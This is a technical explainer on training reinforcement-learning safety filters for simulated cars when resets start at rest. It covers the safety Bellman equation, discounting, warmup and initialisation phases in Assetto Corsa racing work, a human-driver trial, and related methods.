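# Exposing reinforcement-learning agents to near-failure states when simulator resets are uninformative

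## What does a safety learner have to learn, and what does a reset decide?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trial and error. Most of the trials happen in a simulator, where a car can crash without hurting anyone. Engineers usually train such programs to do a task well, such as winning a race. A smaller body of work trains them to foresee and prevent crashes, so that they can monitor a human driver or another controller and override a fatal action. This kind of program, called a safety learner here, needs experience of states in which a crash is close but still avoidable. That experience is scarce in many simulators because every trial starts with the car in a harmless state.

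The *state* x describes the situation at one moment. For a car, it includes position, speed, heading and anything else that affects what happens next. The agent is the program in control, and its *action* u is what it does in that state, such as setting the steering, throttle and brake. The simulator's physics then produce the next state, f(x,u). A *policy* is a rule for picking an action in each state. An *episode* is one run, from a first state to a crash, a time limit or some other stopping condition. The simulator then performs a *reset*, which begins a new episode by placing the agent in a start state drawn from a probability distribution called the *start distribution*. Many algorithms keep a *replay buffer*, a store of recorded steps from which they draw random batches to train on.

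The University of Toronto's *Reinforcement Learning* course slides give the probability of an episode as the probability of the start state multiplied, for every step, by the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability that the physics lead to the next state. Training changes the policy but not the physics, and the start distribution stays the same unless someone deliberately changes the reset.

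### The braking car

Suppose a car is travelling at v m/s straight towards a wall d metres away, and its brakes can slow it at 8 m/s². The state is the pair (d, v). The car needs v²/16 metres to stop, which is 100 m at 40 m/s (144 km/h) and zero at rest.

The *failure set* contains the states that count as already failed, here those with d below zero. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety system for the racing simulator Assetto Corsa, which is the fullest published case of the problem. Its failure set contains every state in which the car is off the track or touching another car. A *margin function* g(x) gives each state a number that is negative inside the failure set and increases as the state gets further from it. For the braking car, g is d.

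The margin is easy to compute but a poor guide to danger. At 40 m/s with 60 m to go, the car has a margin of 60, yet even under full braking it will hit the wall 1.8 seconds later at 25 m/s. It is in an *unrecoverable state*, one that is not yet a failure but from which every policy fails. The *safe set*, which some papers call the viability kernel, contains the states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. For the car, these are the states where v²/16 is at most d. A *near-failure state* lies inside the safe set but close to its boundary, where few actions still avoid failure. In the table below, a safe state counts as near-failure if the car would become unrecoverable after coasting for another half-second, a threshold chosen arbitrarily.

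| Speed | Unrecoverable if the wall is nearer than | Near-failure band | Comfortably safe beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | never | none | any distance |
| 10 m/s | 6.25 m | 6.25 to 11.25 m | 11.25 m |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | 25 to 35 m | 35 m |
| 30 m/s | 56.25 m | 56.25 to 71.25 m | 71.25 m |
| 40 m/s | 100 m | 100 to 120 m | 120 m |

At rest there is no band at all. A stationary car can put off braking for ever, even a metre from the wall.

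The learner has to find the *safety value function* V(x), the smallest margin the agent will meet from state x if it acts as safely as possible. *CrossSafe* (2026), which covers safety systems for several kinds of robot, formally defines it the same way, as the maximum over all policies of the minimum margin over all future times. For the braking car, V = d − v²/16, the gap left once the car has stopped. If V is negative, the road is too short by |V| metres.

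A second function, Q(x,u), is the same quantity after taking action u first. For the car at 40 m/s with 104 m to go, V is 4. If it brakes fully for the next tenth of a second, Q is still 4. If it coasts for that tenth, Q is 0. If it accelerates at 4 m/s² instead, Q is about −2, so near the boundary a tenth of a second of the wrong action can make failure unavoidable.

A *safety filter* is a monitor that changes a driver's or policy's action when that action would lead out of the safe set. The simplest kind passes the driver's action through while V is positive and switches to the *fallback policy* when V reaches zero. The fallback policy's only purpose is to avoid failure, so it picks the action with the highest Q. For the braking car, that means full braking at 100 m.

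Such a filter uses only the sign of V, so an error in V matters only if it changes the sign. Overestimating V by 10 m makes no difference when the wall is 500 m away, but at the boundary it delays braking until the wall is 90 m away, and the car hits the wall at nearly 13 m/s. The learner therefore has to be accurate in a thin strip of states on both sides of the boundary.

### The safety Bellman equation

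The value function satisfies an equation that links each state to the next one, which engineers call the safety Bellman equation:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x,u)) }

Here g(x) is the current margin, and V(f(x,u)) is the worst margin from the next state onwards if the agent takes action u. The maximum over u is the best such value the agent can achieve, and the outer minimum takes the smaller of that value and g(x).

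One can solve the equation by starting from the guess V = g and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. With steps of one second, the value for the car at 40 m/s and 60 m runs 60, 24, −4, −24, −36, −40 and then stops changing. Its sign is correct after two rounds and its size after five. Each round carries information about the crash one step further back from the wall, through the states in between. The value at 60 m depends on the value at 24 m and 32 m/s, which depends on the value at the next state, and so on. A learner working from a replay buffer therefore needs recorded steps from that whole chain.

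A computer can do this on a grid for a car whose state has two variables. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) puts the practical limit at about five. The Assetto Corsa agent observes 133 numbers at each step. Researchers are therefore interested in reinforcement learning, which replaces the grid with a neural network and learns from sampled experience instead of sweeping over every grid point.

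Ordinary reinforcement learning, however, maximises a sum of rewards, so good moments can offset bad ones. For example, a drive with margins of 50, 50, −1 and 50 metres has a larger sum than a drive with four margins of 10 metres (149 against 40), even though the first contains a crash. Scoring each drive by its worst margin gives −1 and 10, which correctly ranks the second drive higher. *Dual-Objective reinforcement learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* (2025) draws the same contrast between the usual additive update and one that carries the worst penalty along a trajectory.

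A learner that maximizes a sum of rewards can be given a large penalty for crashing, but the penalty has to be tuned, and even then its effect may not spread back far enough. Hsu and colleagues tried this on a simulated particle that had to reach a target without touching obstacles. With a crash penalty of 1, equal to the reward for reaching the target, the sum-based learner did reasonably well, though its paths often ran close to the obstacles. With a penalty of 0.1, it learned much more slowly than the learner that tracked the worst margin. When the researchers put two thin obstacles in the way, the sum-based policies failed to steer round them from the blocked region.

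The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the sum-based learner used a discount factor of 0.95, which gave distant events far less weight than the other learner's 0.9999. But the argument from the two drives doesn't depend on the experiment.

### Why the equation needs a discount

The plain equation has a defect: it has false solutions. Suppose a network starts out with V = −1000 everywhere, and no margin is that low. Then the minimum of g and −1000 is −1000 in every state, the equation holds exactly, and no amount of data will correct the guess. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, pointed this out and proposed a discounted version of the problem. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, carried the idea over to standard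 learning algorithms. They checked the results against analytic and numerical solutions, and learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions. The form that Hsu and colleagues attribute to them, and then extend to tasks with a target to reach, is this:

V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x,u)) }

The discount factor γ is a number just below 1, and one can read it as the chance that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ the episode ends here and only the present margin counts. With probability γ it goes on, and the old equation applies. The false solutions vanish, because the first term ties every state to its real margin. Each round of updates now shrinks the largest gap between any two guesses by at least the factor γ (mathematicians call this a contraction), so the process reaches the same answer from any starting guess. As γ approaches 1,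 that answer approaches the undiscounted value. Recent work still builds on the equation: *λ-Reachability* (2026) starts from it for humanoid robots, and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses a discounted operator of the same family for cars. (Signs differ between papers. In *λ-Reachability*, and in most of Hsu and colleagues' paper, positive numbers mean failure.)

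Discounting makes the learned safe set too large, because the present margin is never smaller than the worst margin ahead, so mixing it in can only raise the value. For the braking car at 40 m/s, with the discount factor (γ = 0.992) and control rate (30 steps a second) that Oh and colleagues report, the exact solution of the discounted equation reaches zero about 69 m from the wall, while the true limit is 100 m. A car that waited until then to brake would hit the wall at 22 m/s. A learner can therefore solve its equation perfectly and still be wrong about where the safe set ends. These figures are calculated for a toy example, not measured on the racing filter, which intervenes more gradually and had near-zero failures in published experiments.

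With γ = 0.9999 the error falls to half a metre. But learning slows down, because halving an error is guaranteed only after about 6,900 rounds, compared with 86 at γ = 0.992. Hsu and colleagues found that starting with γ as high as 0.99 made convergence extremely slow, and in several problems they started at 0.8 and raised it towards 1 in stages. They also note that their version for tasks with a target is guaranteed to err on the side of caution, while the safety-only equation is not. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) raises a related objection, that some discounted formulations achieve contraction by changing what the value means.

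### What the reset fixes

A discount close to 1 does not help if the data are missing. Hsu and colleagues proved that their learning rule converges to the right values on a finite grid of states and actions, provided that exploration never stops, random starts can land in any state, and the policy can try any action. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks. A reset that always leaves the car at a standstill does not meet the condition on starts. The car may still reach the dangerous states by driving there, but then the contents of the buffer depend on where the current policy drives, which affects the values the network learns.

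In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) study an agent that learns a task while a perfect safety filter corrects its actions. They assume that every training episode starts inside the safe set. This assumption is sensible when the filter already exists, but someone still trying to learn the filter first has to find the boundary between safe and unsafe states, which is hard to do with examples from only the safe side.

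### Meanings of "warmup"

One common remedy goes by the name of *warmup*, and the word has several other uses in neighbouring work.

In the racing work of Oh and colleagues, the first part of an episode is used to get the car out of its reset state. The simulator resets the car to a standstill, and an already trained driving policy brings it up to speed before the learner starts to record data.

Users of replay-buffer algorithms often give the same name to the opening steps of a training run, when the agent acts at random to put initial data in the buffer. This happens once per run, not once per episode. It also does little to compensate for an uninformative reset, because a car that starts at rest and receives random pedal inputs will mostly fill the buffer with slow driving.

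The word can also mean fitting the value network to the margin function before reinforcement learning begins. Hsu and colleagues did this in three of their four test problems and called it "initialization". It gives the network the starting guess V = g. Akametalu and colleagues explain that the undiscounted method needs this guess to reach the right solution, while the discounted method does not. This fitting doesn't change where any episode starts. In traffic simulation, a warmup is the initial period of a run, when vehicles fill the empty roads.

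From here on, *warmup* means driving the car out of its reset state at the start of an episode.

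## Why does restarting from a safe state starve the learner of dangerous examples?

A car that starts every episode at rest has to gain speed before anything can go wrong. It then fails within moments, and the simulator puts it back at rest. Most of the recorded data therefore show the car gaining speed, and little of it shows the car in danger.

### One episode of the braking car

Suppose the braking car starts 300 m from the wall and accelerates at 4 m/s². After t seconds its speed is 4t and it has covered 2t² metres, so its spare distance V is 300 − 3t². V reaches zero after 10 seconds, when the car is doing 40 m/s with 100 m to go, which is its stopping distance at that speed.

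At 30 steps a second the run-up takes 300 steps, and for the first 150 of them V is at least 225 m. By the end V is shrinking by 60 m every second, 40 m because the wall is getting nearer and 20 m because the stopping distance is growing. The last 5 m of spare distance disappears in 2 or 3 steps. If the car keeps accelerating, it hits the wall 2.2 seconds later.

| Part of the episode | Steps | Share |
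|---|---|---|
| Comfortably safe | 290 | 79% |
| Near-failure | 10 | 3% |
| Unrecoverable but not yet crashed | 67 | 18% |
| Crashed | 1 | under 1% |

Oh and colleagues trained their networks on random batches of 128 steps. If a buffer held only episodes like this one, such a batch would contain, on average, less than one step from the last 5 m.

Stopping just in time can produce more near-failure data than crashing. Suppose the driver brakes fully with 5 m to spare. V stays at 5 m until the car stops, and by the half-second definition used earlier, the car remains in a near-failure state until its speed drops below 10 m/s. That gives about 110 near-failure steps of braking, roughly ten times as many as the crash. But the driver has to approach the limit at full speed and then stop in time. Braking 100 m early produces no near-failure steps.

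The fallback policy won't produce dangerous examples by itself, because a car that never leaves its start state almost never fails. Random exploration moves the car a little, but nothing in the objective favours speed. Although Oh and colleagues end an episode when the car has stood still for too long, the next episode also begins at a standstill.

On a race track, resets also make it hard to retry a corner at speed. Assetto Corsa puts a crashed car on the nearest point of a reference path, a recommended line round the circuit. A car that misses a hairpin at speed therefore restarts near the hairpin and takes it slowly. To try the corner at racing speed again, it has to drive most of a lap without crashing. A policy rarely gets that far until it is skilled enough that it rarely misses the corner.

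### How the errors spread

The shortage matters more because the errors it causes spread beyond the states that lack data. Each training target depends on the network's own estimate for the next state, so an error in that estimate makes the target wrong too.

When the car is travelling at 40 m/s with exactly 100 m to go, V is zero. After one second of full braking it is doing 32 m/s with 64 m to go, and V is still zero. If the buffer has no data near this second state, the network might wrongly estimate V there as 20 m. The margin is 64 m, which is more than 20 m, so the minimum in the safety Bellman equation doesn't correct the error. Repeated updates then propagate it back to the state at 100 m. Discounting shrinks the error, but with γ = 0.992 about 16 m of it remains after the 30 steps. The filter then treats a car with no room left as if it had 16 m to spare.

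The maximum over actions makes matters worse because it passes on overestimates more readily than underestimates. In the earlier example at 40 m/s with 104 m to go, braking was worth 4 and accelerating about −2. If the network overestimates the value of accelerating by 10, the target rises from 4 to about 8. If it underestimates that value by 10, the target stays at 4 because braking still has the highest value. So where data are missing, the errors that reach the target tend to be overestimates. The most direct correction is a recorded episode in which the car accelerates from that state and crashes.

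In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) measured this kind of optimism in five navigation tasks. A simulated robot had to reach a goal or complete a task while avoiding hazards, and it incurred a cost only when it did something unsafe. Li and colleagues compared the networks' predicted costs with the costs recorded in evaluation runs. Early in training the predictions were too low, and the robots exceeded their cost limits in both training and testing. The researchers concluded that for tasks with sparse costs, this underestimation is the main bottleneck, more than the choice of exploration strategy.

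Their learners add up costs, so the result applies only by analogy to one that learns worst margins. A margin function helps by giving a number at every step, a much denser signal than an occasional cost, but the margin of the braking car contains no information about its speed. Li and colleagues also tried a denser danger signal in driving tasks, with costs based on the time left before a collision. Learning was faster at first, but the final policies were worse than those trained with a plain cost for each unsafe event. Li and colleagues give no figures for this comparison.

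### Better policies supply fewer failures

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a robot's task policy together with a second policy that returns the robot to its start state. The second policy takes over when the next action looks irreversible. They acknowledge that, with any such method, an agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one.

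Caution can also cut off exploration. In a small grid world experiment, a stricter threshold for taking over reduced manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. With still stricter thresholds, agents that relied on the average or the lowest of several value estimates failed to solve the task, and only agents that used the highest estimate explored efficiently. The choice of estimate made little difference in continuous control tasks, so this result isn't general.

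Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, name the problem and analyze it mathematically. A network learns by computing from each sample a direction in which to change its parameters, then averaging these directions over many samples. Suppose that only a share ρ of the samples is informative, and that the rest contribute nothing on average but are just as noisy. Liu and Feng prove that the variance of the plain average is then at least 1/ρ times what it would be if the uninformative samples were set to zero. If ρ is one in a million, the variance is at least a million times as large.

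The assumption about noise is strong, though Liu and Feng argue that it's reasonable early in training, when the network's parameters are close to random. A safety learner with a margin function doesn't exactly fit the other assumption either, because ordinary steps carry some information about margins. I would not apply the factor of a million to the racing filter, for instance.

Their remarks on which samples are informative are easier to transfer. They argue that the informative set should include near misses as well as crashes, and should leave out the early part of a crash trajectory, before any danger has arisen. For the braking car, this would exclude most of the 290 comfortable steps.

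*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) describes a related problem in testing, where plain random sampling is an inefficient way to find the failures of a well-designed system. Estimating a failure rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 failures. Collecting them takes about 1,000 episodes if the policy crashes in one episode out of 10, but 100,000 if it crashes in one out of 1,000. At 12 seconds per episode, testing time rises from about three hours to two weeks.

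The wait can't be shortened by running Assetto Corsa faster. *A Simulation Benchmark for Autonomous Racing with Large-Scale Human Data* (2024), which describes a public interface to Assetto Corsa, reports that the simulator runs only in real time, although several machines can run copies in parallel.

Li and colleagues' driving experiments show the same decline. One of their scenarios, run in the traffic simulator SMARTS, was a left turn at an intersection without traffic lights. The agent trained with their algorithm, COX-Q, had 1,123 collisions and road departures during about half a million training steps. The finished policy had 14 in 2,000 test episodes. At that rate, collecting another 1,123 would take about 160,000 episodes.

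However, more failures in training did not reliably produce a safer policy. A competing method had 3,589 such events in training, 2,466 more, but still had 19 in the test. The difference between 14 and 19 could easily be chance, and the researchers trained each method only once.

A replay buffer softens the decline because it keeps old crashes available. Oh and colleagues used a buffer with room for 20 million steps and trained for 12.8 million, so it could keep every step. But the old crashes came from earlier, less skilled policies, so they include few states in which a competent driver would only just fail.

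### What simulators allow

How far an engineer can avoid this problem depends on the simulator. In the Assetto Corsa reset that Oh and colleagues describe, the car always starts at zero speed, at the nearest point on the reference path. Even this ability to reset was added by the developers of the public interface, who built a function into their plug-in that returns the car to the track and call it essential for reinforcement learning.

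MetaDrive, an open-source driving simulator, gives users more control over the starting state. According to its *Configuration* page, the car starts by default 5 m along the starting lane, with no sideways offset and no assigned speed, so it is presumably at rest. The user can instead set an exact position, heading and speed. The braking car could then start at 40 m/s with 105 m to go, without its ten-second run-up.

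In CARLA, another widely used driving simulator, the user has to give a location and a rotation to place a vehicle, and each map comes with a list of recommended points, according to the *Actors and blueprints* guide. The user sets the speed with a separate command. According to the *Python API reference* for version 0.9.10, an older release, the new speed takes effect two frames later, and friction and other forces act on it in that frame, so a user who asks for 40 m/s may get slightly less.

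CARLA also prevents a vehicle from being placed where it would collide with something. This check only covers location, so a car can still start a few metres from a wall, moving too fast to brake in time. An engineer who sets position and speed independently can easily create unrecoverable states by accident.

Danger can also come from traffic. By default, an episode in highway-env, a simpler simulator of motorway driving, lasts 40 seconds and has 50 other vehicles. Its start options include the car's lane and the initial spacing of the traffic. In EnvPool's version, the user can fix the lane or have it chosen at random.

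By default, other vehicles in MetaDrive stand still until the learner's car comes near, according to the simulator's *Environments* page, so the learner also starts with little moving traffic around it. Raising the traffic density setting from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the average number of vehicles on a map from 8 to 43. Denser traffic produces more encounters per kilometre from the same start state, but it doesn't determine how fast the learner's car is going when it meets another vehicle.

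The most flexible kind of reset can restore any saved state. Eysenbach and colleagues note that some training methods depend on this ability and that it is available mainly in simulation. For the braking car, a saved state is two numbers. For a racing car, it includes everything that affects what happens next, such as the motion of the tyres and the positions of the opponents. In Oh and colleagues' work, the policy's observations also include measurements and control inputs from the last four time steps, so restoring only the physics would give the policy an incorrect history.

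### Ending the episode at a crash

Most driving setups end an episode when the car crashes. Oh and colleagues end it as soon as the margin turns negative. Each crash then supplies at most one failed state, and the car must repeat the full run-up before it can fail again, which takes the braking car at least 12 seconds.

The rule also removes information about how bad a failure is. In the earlier example, the car starts braking 60 m from the wall and hits it at 25 m/s. It is then moving 0.83 m per step, so the first negative margin is between 0 and −0.83 m. If the run continued past the wall, as it could past the edge of a track, the margin would fall to −40 m. Under the rule, all unrecoverable states have values just below zero, so an error of a metre or two is enough to make them look safe.

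Discounting adds to this problem. For the car at 40 m/s, the exact solution reaches zero at 69 m. With γ = 0.992, that distance shrinks to less than 20 m if the run stops at the crash and the learner takes the last recorded margin as the final value. A programmer can avoid this by giving every crash a large negative value or by using value targets that account for recovery after a crash.

The obvious alternative is to let the episode continue after a failure, as MetaDrive's safety environments do. A car that hits a traffic cone or another vehicle incurs a cost and drives on. It can meet the next obstacle while still at speed, so one episode can contain several failures without a new run-up.

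Li and colleagues tried the same thing in SMARTS and gave it up. In their intersection scenarios, a car that left the road often stayed off it until the episode ended, and early in training the replay buffer filled with useless unsafe steps. Their episodes last up to 60 seconds, with four decisions a second, so a car that leaves the road after 10 seconds can supply 40 steps on the road and 200 off it. They say continuing the episode severely hindered learning, but they report no numbers. In their final setup, the episode ends when the car collides, leaves the road or drives on the wrong side.

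Eysenbach and colleagues saw similar waste in a simulated running robot that could fall off a cliff. Falling did not end the episode, so under standard training the robot spent exploration time at the bottom waiting for a reset. The Assetto Corsa interface ends an episode when three or more wheels leave the track, or when the speed stays below 5 km/h for more than two seconds. In its developers' experiments, this made learning from scratch much more data-efficient, though their agents were learning to set fast laps, and time off the track is of little use for that.

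The difference seems to be whether the car can recover. After clipping a cone, the car is still on the road, moving fast, and can fail again in an informative way. If it gets stuck in a field, it produces hundreds of nearly identical failed states, which crowd out the near-failure states just as the slow run-up does.

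## How can a learner reach dangerous states when the reset cannot be changed?

When every episode has to begin with a stationary car, something has to drive the car into danger before the safety learner can practise saving it. Oh and colleagues start each episode with a separate racing policy, followed by a run of deliberately bad actions. Some earlier researchers instead recorded failures in a separate stage before the main training, and others trained the safety learner alongside a policy that was still learning to drive.

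### An episode in three phases

The racing policy drives in the warmup phase, and the bad actions follow in the initialisation phase. The safety learner then takes over and tries to save the car. With the settings that Oh and colleagues report, one episode runs like this:

1. The simulator places the car at rest on the nearest point of the reference path, facing along it.
2. The program picks a warmup driver, which is an overtaking policy with probability 0.6 and otherwise a nominal policy that ignores opponents. It draws a time limit between 0 and 25 seconds. With probability 0.4, it also allows heavy braking to end this warmup early.
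3. The warmup driver races until the time runs out. The phase can end sooner, with probability 0.25, if the car gets closer to an opponent than a distance drawn between 6 and 36 m. If step 2 allowed the braking exit, each step with a brake input above 0.6 and a speed above 40 m/s also ends the phase with probability 0.25.
4. The program picks a way of choosing bad actions: adversarial (probability 0.3), random (0.3) or mixed (0.4). With probability 0.4, it also switches on a full-throttle mode.
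5. At each step the program chooses an action. The adversarial scheme takes the action with the lowest Q, the random scheme takes any action, and the mixed scheme tosses a coin between the two. In full-throttle mode only the steering is free, while the throttle opens and the brake releases.
6. If Q for the chosen action is below 2, the initialisation phase ends with probability 0.2. Otherwise the program goes back to step 5.
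7. The learner takes over. The program stores each step in the replay buffer and updates the networks once per step. When the margin turns negative, or the car has stood still for too long, the episode ends and the next one begins at step 1.

Both warmup drivers are reinforcement-learning policies that receive the same 133 numbers as the safety learner. At each step the nominal policy earns a reward of (v/300)(1 − d/12), where v is the car's speed and d its distance from the reference path. The reward grows with speed and falls to zero 12 m from the path. The overtaking policy earns the same reward, plus a bonus when it gains on the nearest opponent within 100 m or, once ahead, pulls away. While it earns the bonus, an extra term cancels the penalty for leaving the path, so the car can swing out to pass. A collision ends the overtaking policy's training episode, so it loses all later rewards,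 but as Oh and colleagues point out, this doesn't guarantee that it avoids collisions.

The braking exit makes the next phase more dangerous. A good racing policy brakes hard close to the last point from which it can still take a corner. If the warmup ends there and full-throttle mode is on, the car arrives at the corner accelerating. Oh and colleagues added this mode because their filter has to work for human drivers, who often miss the braking point and keep the throttle open. In episodes that allow the braking exit, half a second of hard braking at 30 steps a second ends the warmup about 99% of the time.

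With a varying time limit, hand-overs happen at many speeds and places. The car still can't retry the same corner quickly, because 25 seconds covers only part of a lap.

### Why warmup was not enough

Oh and colleagues argue that their well-trained warmup drivers rarely bring the car close to failure because these drivers tend to stay on the reference path and avoid collisions. The researchers say the safety learner needs data from the whole range of states and actions, including actions that no good driver would take.

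Suppose the braking car's warmup ends at 40 m/s, 150 m from the wall, so V is 50. A learner that already brakes well will stop 50 m short of the wall and never enter a near-failure state. If the initialisation phase first holds the throttle open, V falls to 2 in about 23 steps, less than a second, and the learner starts with only 2 m to spare.

The learner may even take over with too little room to stop. Once Q is below 2, the phase lasts another five steps on average (one divided by 0.2, counting the step on which it ends). At full throttle, the car in the braking example loses about 2 m of V per step, so at an average hand-over it is 7 or 8 m short of the room it needs. Even with full braking it will hit the wall at about 11 m/s. Most hand-overs in this toy example come when the crash is already unavoidable. These states are still of some use, since the learner has to know both sides of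 the boundary, but it can't practise a rescue from them. On a race track the margin is the distance to the track edge or the nearest car, which often shrinks more slowly than the distance to a wall straight ahead, so the proportion of unrecoverable hand-overs will differ. Oh and colleagues don't report what share of their hand-overs were recoverable.

The threshold of 2 also relies on the network that is still being trained. New networks usually give values near zero for every input, so early in training the test in step 6 probably succeeds almost everywhere, and the initialisation phase ends after a few steps wherever the car is. Later the threshold begins to distinguish dangerous states, but those the network hasn't learned to recognise won't trigger the hand-over.

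Oh and colleagues describe adding steps to the replay buffer only in the last phase. If so, the bad actions that bring the car into danger don't become training data. The safety Bellman equation could use them, because its target depends on the best action from the next state onwards, regardless of how the present action was chosen. Without them, bad actions near the boundary have to come from the learner's own exploration.

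Some details needed to rebuild the pipeline are also missing or inconsistent. Oh and colleagues write in the text that the braking exit applies above 40 m/s, but in their list of settings they write "under". Ending the warmup above that speed fits the purpose better, because the car then still has most of its speed to lose. It isn't clear whether the program tests the 0.25 chance of stopping near an opponent once or at every step, which makes a large difference at 30 steps a second. The batch size is 128 in the text and 256 in the settings. The training pseudocode leaves out the warmup and initialisation phases, so someone who followed it literally would train from a standstill.

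### What the phases cost

Training took more than three weeks for 12.8 million environment steps on a single machine with one graphics card. Oh and colleagues attribute this mainly to the simulator, which runs only in real time, and say the warmup and initialisation phases took up most of the time.

The 12.8 million steps are probably the learner's own steps alone, although Oh and colleagues don't say so outright. They give 30 steps a second as the control rate of the interface that connects the filter to the simulator, but they don't state separately that training ran at that rate. If it did, 12.8 million steps last 4.9 days. At 25 steps a second, the rate used for the experiments in *A Simulation Benchmark for Autonomous Racing with Large-Scale Human Data*, they last 5.9 days. Both figures are about a quarter of three weeks. The remaining 15 or 16 days went mostly on driving that never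 reached the replay buffer.

If the two preparatory phases took 12 seconds per episode, about half the maximum for warmup alone, there were roughly 115,000 episodes, each with less than four seconds of recorded driving. Time spent on resets would mean fewer episodes, with more recorded driving in each.

Oh and colleagues also say that the phases shorten training, because they avoid trivial low-speed states. This doesn't contradict the figure of two weeks or more. Without the phases, the car would still have to accelerate from rest in real time, the program would record every harmless step, and a learner that only avoids failure might never get up to speed.

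Because only a quarter of the driving is recorded, the phases save time only if the recorded steps are more than about four times as useful. When the braking car accelerates from rest into the wall, about 3% of its steps are near-failure, so the phases match the plain reset once about 12% of the recorded steps are near-failure. That seems easy to reach when every recorded episode begins at the edge of failure. The comparison also favors the plain reset, because it assumes the driver heads for the wall at full throttle every time. But it accounts only for the quantity of near-failure data, and Oh and colleagues measured neither the share of such steps nor the time that plain resets would have needed.

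The three weeks don't seem to include two other kinds of work, since Oh and colleagues list neither. Someone has to train the nominal and overtaking policies beforehand. For comparison, the benchmark's developers trained the same algorithm, soft actor-critic, to drive fast laps in the same model of car, and published 10 million steps of that training for each of three tracks. At 25 steps a second, that is 4.6 days per track. Someone also has to choose the settings, which include more than a dozen probabilities and thresholds, and the researchers report no search over them.

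Running the simulator on more machines would shorten the wait, since Oh and colleagues collected data from a single copy. Five copies would cut three weeks of driving to about four days, if training could keep pace with the data.

### The trial with 83 drivers

Oh and colleagues tested the result on people. They recruited 83 volunteers, most of whom had driven a car but never raced, and had them use a steering wheel and pedals to drive the virtual car and circuit, Silverstone, that the researchers had used in training. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then for a ten-minute middle session, then for another five minutes without help. In the middle session, 29 people had a gradual filter, 29 had a last-resort filter and 25 had none. The researchers told all of them only that they might receive AI assistance.

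Both filters used the same learned Q. The last-resort filter switches to the fallback policy when V reaches zero. The gradual filter searches for the action closest to the driver's own that keeps Q at 70% of V or more. Suppose the braking car is doing 40 m/s with 104 m to go, so V is 4 and Q must be at least 2.8. Coasting for one step, a thirtieth of a second, gives a Q of 2.7. The gradual filter therefore applies about a tenth of full braking, while the last-resort filter would still do nothing.

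Drivers using the gradual filter had close to zero failures overall, significantly fewer than unassisted drivers. They also left the track significantly less often per minute. They had fewer collisions per minute spent within 3 m of an opponent, but this difference was not significant. The gradual filter did not perform significantly better than the last-resort filter on any of these measures. It intervened for 30% of the session, compared with 20% for the last-resort filter, but made smaller corrections, and its drivers reported significantly more control, smoothness and satisfaction than the last-resort group.

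Oh and colleagues offer two explanations for the result on collisions. First, the learner could not train against opponents that deliberately tried to hit it, because Assetto Corsa doesn't let users control the opponents. The researchers would not have wanted such training anyway, because a learner that expects its neighbours to hit it can never race side by side. Second, they suspect an undercount among unassisted drivers, who often overtook too fast and left the track without touching anyone.

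The first explanation fits the design of the phases. Warmup creates encounters with other cars, through the overtaking policy and the exit near opponents, but in the initialisation phase only the learner's own car takes bad actions. The training therefore contains many badly driven approaches to a corner, but no opponent that swerves on purpose. It should protect better against leaving the track than against collisions, which is the pattern in the trial. Still, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the filter does nothing against collisions, and the possible undercount would hide a real benefit.

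The trial shows that a filter trained with warmup and initialisation can keep ordinary drivers on a familiar track, but not whether the filter needed those phases or which of the two mattered more. Both filters shared one set of networks, trained with both phases, and the unassisted group had no filter. The only ablation (an experiment that removes or varies one part of a system) varied the percentage in the 70% rule from 0 to 90%, with the overtaking policy in place of human drivers. Oh and colleagues report no networks trained from plain resets, and none trained with warmup but without the bad actions.

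The networks also appear to have still had errors after training. At first the researchers let the gradual filter search all possible actions for the one closest to the driver's that satisfied the 70% rule. The safety results were unsatisfactory, which they attributed to errors in the learned Q. A search over all actions tends to find any action that the network wrongly rates as safe. They then restricted the search to 2,000 candidates on a straight line between the driver's action and the fallback policy's action, and the near-zero failures come from this restricted version.

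*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) provides a partial comparison on a different machine, a simulated robot hand that turns objects without dropping them. It tests a new filter against the same two types that Oh and colleagues tested. During training, the researchers added noise to the task policy's proposed actions so that the new filter would see more varied proposals. Removing the noise made no significant difference to safety or performance in simulation, but they kept it for the variety. The noise serves a somewhat similar purpose to the random actions in the racing pipeline. However, a hand can drop an object within moments of picking it up, without a ten-second run-up, so the result is weak evidence about a car that starts at rest.

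### Recording failures before the main training

The older alternative is to let the learner fail first in a setting where failure does no harm. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained a *safety critic* this way. The critic is a network that estimates the risk of failure for each state and action. They then used it to protect a policy learning a new task. They called the method SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning).

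Their critic doesn't learn the worst margin ahead. It learns from a label I, which is 1 in a failed state and 0 everywhere else, through this equation:

Q(x,u) = I(x) + (1 − I(x)) γ E[Q(x′,u′)]

Here x′ is the next state, u′ is the action the policy takes there, and E is the average over possible outcomes. Without the discount, Q would be the probability that the policy eventually fails.

In the first stage, a policy learns an easy version of the task with an algorithm that rewards varied behaviour, and the simulator resets it after each failure. After each batch of steps, the program runs several complete episodes in which a critic estimates the risk of each action and blocks any action above a limit. The program trains the critic only on these episodes. In the second stage, the policy learns the new task. The critic still blocks risky actions and also restrains changes to the policy, but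 the published algorithm no longer updates the critic.

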